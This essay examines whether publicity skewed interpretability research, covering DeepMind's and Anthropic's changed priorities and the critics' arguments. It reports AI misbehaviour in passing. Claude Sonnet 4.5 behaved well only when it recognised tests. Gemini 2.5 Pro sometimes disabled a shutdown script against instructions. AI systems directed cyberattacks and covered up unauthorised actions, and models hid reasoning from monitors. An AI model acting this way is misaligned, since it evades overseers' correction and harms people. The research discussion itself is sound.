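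A high citation count can also mean that people are using a method, disputing it or mentioning it as background. Showing that a demonstration distorted research would require knowing what the same researchers would have done without it. A rough substitute would be to track individual researchers from before May 2024 until after it, and compare how often those who had worked on evaluation moved to finding features with how often similar researchers in other parts of machine learning changed subject. The conference records for such a study are public, but they don't include blog posts.

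## What researchers and laboratories say about their priorities

Researchers' own statements are the most direct evidence of why they chose their subjects, which counts of papers can't show. But these statements may be biased, because laboratory teams have employers, several critics favour rival methods, and defenders want colleagues and funding. A statement deserves the most weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a team admits that it spent months measuring the wrong thing.

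### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, when it published the disappointing results of its tests on harmful requests. In December, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues explained the decision. They had hoped that autoencoders would make any activation readable. In early 2024 they judged new designs by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful the improvement was. If a new design cut the error from 30% to 25%, for example, nobody would know whether it had become easier to catch a model lying.

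The team learned more when it used autoencoders for practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the post, Nanda called them "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. Researchers had used them to find, for instance, that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. But simple probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team still considered autoencoders useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

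Its other main reason was that AI models had changed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic researchers compared Claude's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about talking to a real user, to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they steered the model away from that direction, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The DeepMind team noted that the direction itself might have contained something that made Claude misbehave, but thought this unlikely. Autoencoders did no better than this pair of prompts, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

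In another case, Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a list of mathematics problems to solve and learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Their account is more believable because they work on interpretability and still reported that they hadn't needed to look inside the model.

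The team did not give public attention as a reason. The closest it came was to criticise researchers' taste. Smith, Nanda and the others saw a "strong bias" towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, and admitted to sharing it. They also expected curiosity-driven work to be more common than its value justified, because many researchers like it best. People can have this taste without caring about publicity, though a famous demonstration might strengthen it. The team's silence is only weak evidence that publicity had no influence, since few people would give it as a reason even if it mattered.

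The team also denied that its reason for changing direction was to prove itself useful to Google. It said it had a lot of autonomy, and named people outside AI companies who had argued for much the same approach. The denial by itself proves little, but one of those people, Casper, had asked for practical comparisons in May 2024, well before the team changed direction.

### Anthropic's reasons

A year later, Lindsey explained Anthropic's change of priorities mainly by pointing to new needs, whereas the DeepMind team had written a good deal about disappointing results. One need arises because people may soon be less able to catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder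 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in a model's activations, catching bad behaviour will require monitoring them.

Another need is to explain real incidents. Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey considered these natural questions for interpretability, and the team had put a lot of work into answering them.

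Publicity comes into this account only where Lindsey included "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the things people increasingly need. Explaining incidents to the public gives the team a reason to prefer findings that outsiders can follow, though it is different from seeking attention. A company that sells these models also benefits from showing that it can investigate their failures.

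The two laboratories' decisions were not independent judgments of the older research. Lindsey and several other Anthropic researchers commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, and the post lists Lindsey among the people who influenced its authors' thinking. Neither laboratory gave up basic research. Anthropic's team still studies how models think and how they generalize from training, and the DeepMind team wanted reverse-engineering to continue as one of several bets.

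### The case that attention distorted priorities

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, makes the most direct accusation, that interpretability has gone through one cycle of excitement and disappointment after another. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. The article cites feature visualization, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and two studies of language models. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but it vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. The components they identified did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

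Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". They want the attention the field gets to depend on its track record rather than on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

They also give a reason to expect more failures. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. Such an explanation has to leave things out, probably including the rare cases in which the model behaves dangerously. This is a good argument against hoping for a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single fault. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to badly translated training data without having to describe the rest of the model.

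The shortage of accepted benchmarks may help explain why excitement could get ahead of results. A saliency map or a list of features could look profound for years before anyone designed a test it might fail. In one study that illustrates the danger, researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings are completely known, and got plausible stories that missed how it processes information. On this view, hype not only leads to disappointment but also leaves researchers spending their time disproving findings instead of building on them.

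*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) gives better evidence of which research areas people chose. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie, who taught at similar courses, admitted steering too many students towards the field. Places on interpretability projects were among the hardest to get, and he also worried about the rejected applicants, some of whom lost their motivation.

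Segerie argued that people held interpretability to a lower standard than other research. In 2023, researchers found a general way to make leading chatbots ignore their safety training, without studying the models' internals. He suspected that AI safety researchers would have been far more excited by the same result if it had come from interpretability. This is only a thought experiment, but Casper had made a similar complaint, and later benchmarks such as AxBench gave that complaint some support.

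These figures describe people at the start of their careers, and what a course teaches will affect which projects its students choose. Segerie was less confident that interpretability took too large a share of senior researchers. All his evidence predates Golden Gate Claude, so the chatbot can't have caused the pattern, though the earlier pictures may have contributed. He suspected that Distill, the journal that published *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, had fascinated many people entering machine learning and so helped to speed up AI development. If so, the pictures did harm by bringing more people into building AI, which is a separate problem from drawing interpretability researchers away from testing.

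In the comments under the DeepMind team's post, Hendrycks blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability, and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. When a young field has few agreed tests, newcomers have little to go on except the judgement of people they admire, so one respected researcher's mistake can spread through the field. If Cammarata is right that he and Olah misread the car circuit, that would be an example. But many readers disagreed with Hendrycks, and deference to Olah is hard to distinguish from agreement with good research. Such deference also works through reputation among specialists, and would exist even if the general public had never seen a demonstration of interpretability.

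Hendrycks also has an interest in the outcome. In AI Frontiers, he argued for representation engineering, an alternative he has helped develop that studies patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. It has done fairly well since then. Anthropic's fix for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a direction taken from two contrasting prompts, which is close to what he recommends. That success came after the article, but it makes "roughly nonexistent" too harsh a description of what people have gained by working with activations.

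### Replies from inside the field

Potts (2025) responded to this sort of criticism three months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised about the field's next five years, so neither he nor his audience was neutral. He pointed out that people had once dismissed neural networks as a dead end and that number theory had seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. These cases show that an unfashionable subject can become important, but Potts chose them because they had become important. A fair count would include the subjects that stayed unfashionable for good reason.

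His stronger argument was that studying networks from the inside has already improved them. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method to trace a network's answers back to its input, and this led them to an image recogniser that outperformed its rivals. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, later influenced the design of new kinds of model. Segerie cited the same discovery as a harm, because he thinks more capable AI is more dangerous. So the argument that interpretability improves AI may count against it for someone who mainly wants safer AI.

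Potts conceded that he still had no interpretability success story to cite on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes without analysing its circuits, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expected those tests to fail eventually. By December, DeepMind's team could cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case in which the tests had failed and access to activations had helped. The case supports Potts's plan, although the tool was far simpler than the deep theories he hoped for.

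Nanda's view is especially useful because he once shared the ambitions he now thinks were mistaken. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described "enormous hype" around the field, which had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, said that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to give the strong guarantees some people want. But he thought researchers had already achieved things useful for safety and could achieve many more if they accepted an incomplete understanding.

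Nanda's team wrote in its December post that the optimists were right that looking inside models would reveal things nobody expected, such as Claude's planning of rhymes. The team thought they were wrong to assume that evidence from inside a model is more rigorous than evidence from its behaviour, an assumption it said it had once shared. Nanda has an interest in recruiting people to his new approach, but this admission reflects badly on his team's earlier judgement.

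The negative results also count against the idea that laboratories protect whatever gets attention. DeepMind published its own, and Anthropic reported the side effects of steering. Hendrycks, despite his criticism, thanked Nanda and observed that most people "pivot quietly". On the LessWrong forum profile of Kramár, another member of the DeepMind team, the post announcing the negative results had 113 points from readers' votes, compared with 55 and 63 for two posts about improved autoencoders. Votes on one forum are a crude measure of how specialists received the news, but these readers evidently didn't reward only good news.

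However, publishing a failure does not show that the original investment was sensible. The team says it would have learned faster in 2024 if it had started with practical tasks. Meanwhile, other groups were building on the method.

### Two research communities

People disagree partly because they are describing different bodies of research. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how two communities came to study the insides of language models. The older one belonged to natural language processing and published at that field's conferences. The newer one formed around AI safety and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". Over time, the word "mechanistic" came to indicate a researcher's community as well as a kind of method, so researchers in the two groups could use similar techniques under different names.

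Academics and the AI safety community could easily miss each other's results because they published in different places and met at different events. Much of the safety community's work appeared on forums and company websites, which academics had less reason to follow, while its members could enter the field through a course or a hackathon without reading the older papers. The two groups also wanted different things from the research. Segerie noted that academics had written a vast literature for and against interpretability, but that there was relatively little on whether it was a good strategy for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe.

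Segerie's figures come from courses and hackathons for people interested in AI safety, and Hendrycks and Hiscott single out Anthropic and its associated funders. Famous results could have misdirected the AI safety community while researchers at language-processing conferences carried on much as before. Mosbach and colleagues' citation study would mostly have missed such a change because it left out forum posts.

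By 2025, the separation between academics and safety researchers was no longer complete. The DeepMind team credited people in both groups with reaching its conclusions earlier. Potts, a language-processing researcher, advised a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, and one of his suggestions was that the field should "diversify away from AI safety". Hendrycks and Segerie would see little point in that advice, since they complain that the field already does too little for safety.

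### What else people would have done

Whether the attention was harmful depends on what people would have done without it. The critics give different answers, few of which involve testing interpretability methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott would move effort to representation engineering and other safety research. Segerie wanted more people to work on technical questions in AI policy, benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and explaining AI risk to the public. His list also includes "scary demos", made mostly by editing videos and finding good stories. He objected to what interpretability demonstrations were persuading people to do, not to the use of demonstrations to persuade. The DeepMind team's proposal comes closest to asking for more testing, because it would require every interpretability project to prove its value on a practical task.

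The recruiting figures are consistent with interpretability either taking people from other safety work or bringing new people into AI safety. If a hackathon on another safety topic drew 100 people, one on interpretability would draw 312 at Apart's ratio. The extra 212 might otherwise have worked on other safety problems, or they might have had nothing to do with AI safety. In the second case, some may later move to other safety topics, as Segerie hoped. He compared interpretability to a honeypot and thought it excellent for attracting technical people, most of whom should then do something else. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to ask the participants what else they had considered.

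It is also unclear how many researchers were pursuing the most ambitious goals. Smith, Nanda and the others found it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They believed that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven science, though they had not counted.

In 2023, Segerie argued that monitoring the reasoning a model writes down would be much easier than interpreting its activations, and DeepMind's investigation of Gemini later showed how well this monitoring can work. But Lindsey's report suggests that its advantage is shrinking as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The years spent learning to read activations therefore look more worthwhile than they did in 2023. Segerie could reply that he had also called for regulation and technical work to keep models' reasoning readable, and that the problem would be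 smaller if developers had made that a priority.

### How long to wait for results

Researchers also disagree about how soon their work should produce results. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five, because it thinks AI as capable as people could arrive that soon. When its members explore an idea out of curiosity, they aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with a practical task. They may continue if the idea looks promising, but they have to make a deliberate decision to do so. They acknowledged that this approach could make them miss major breakthroughs, and they disagreed among themselves about how much basic science to do.

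In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right about the history, because Ngo's examples are rare discoveries with enormous effects. Nobody knows whether there is such a discovery to be made in interpretability. Even if there is, it could take thirty years to develop, which would be too late for a danger that arrives in five.

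Ngo also suspected that the desire to persuade an audience could distort practical research. A project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might begin as an attempt to fix them and drift towards producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders. If he is right, researchers who turn from ambitious science to practical work would still be tempted to seek attention, but from different people.

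*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to the practical tasks themselves. Interpretability methods take substantial resources, which they have to justify every time they are compared with prompting or reading a model's output. The research that survives will be whatever does best in these comparisons, even if other research taught people more about how models work. This is the right way for a company to choose a safety tool, but it could lead a scientist to abandon a method that would have become useful later.

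The DeepMind team's favourite example, the work that fixed the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't settle the argument because the researchers who did it didn't work the way the team advises. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues say Lindsey's group usually picks an interesting question and tries one tool after another until it makes sense. Lindsey found practical tasks helpful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thought Lindsey's group was unusually good at this kind of research and did not expect many readers to be able to copy its approach.
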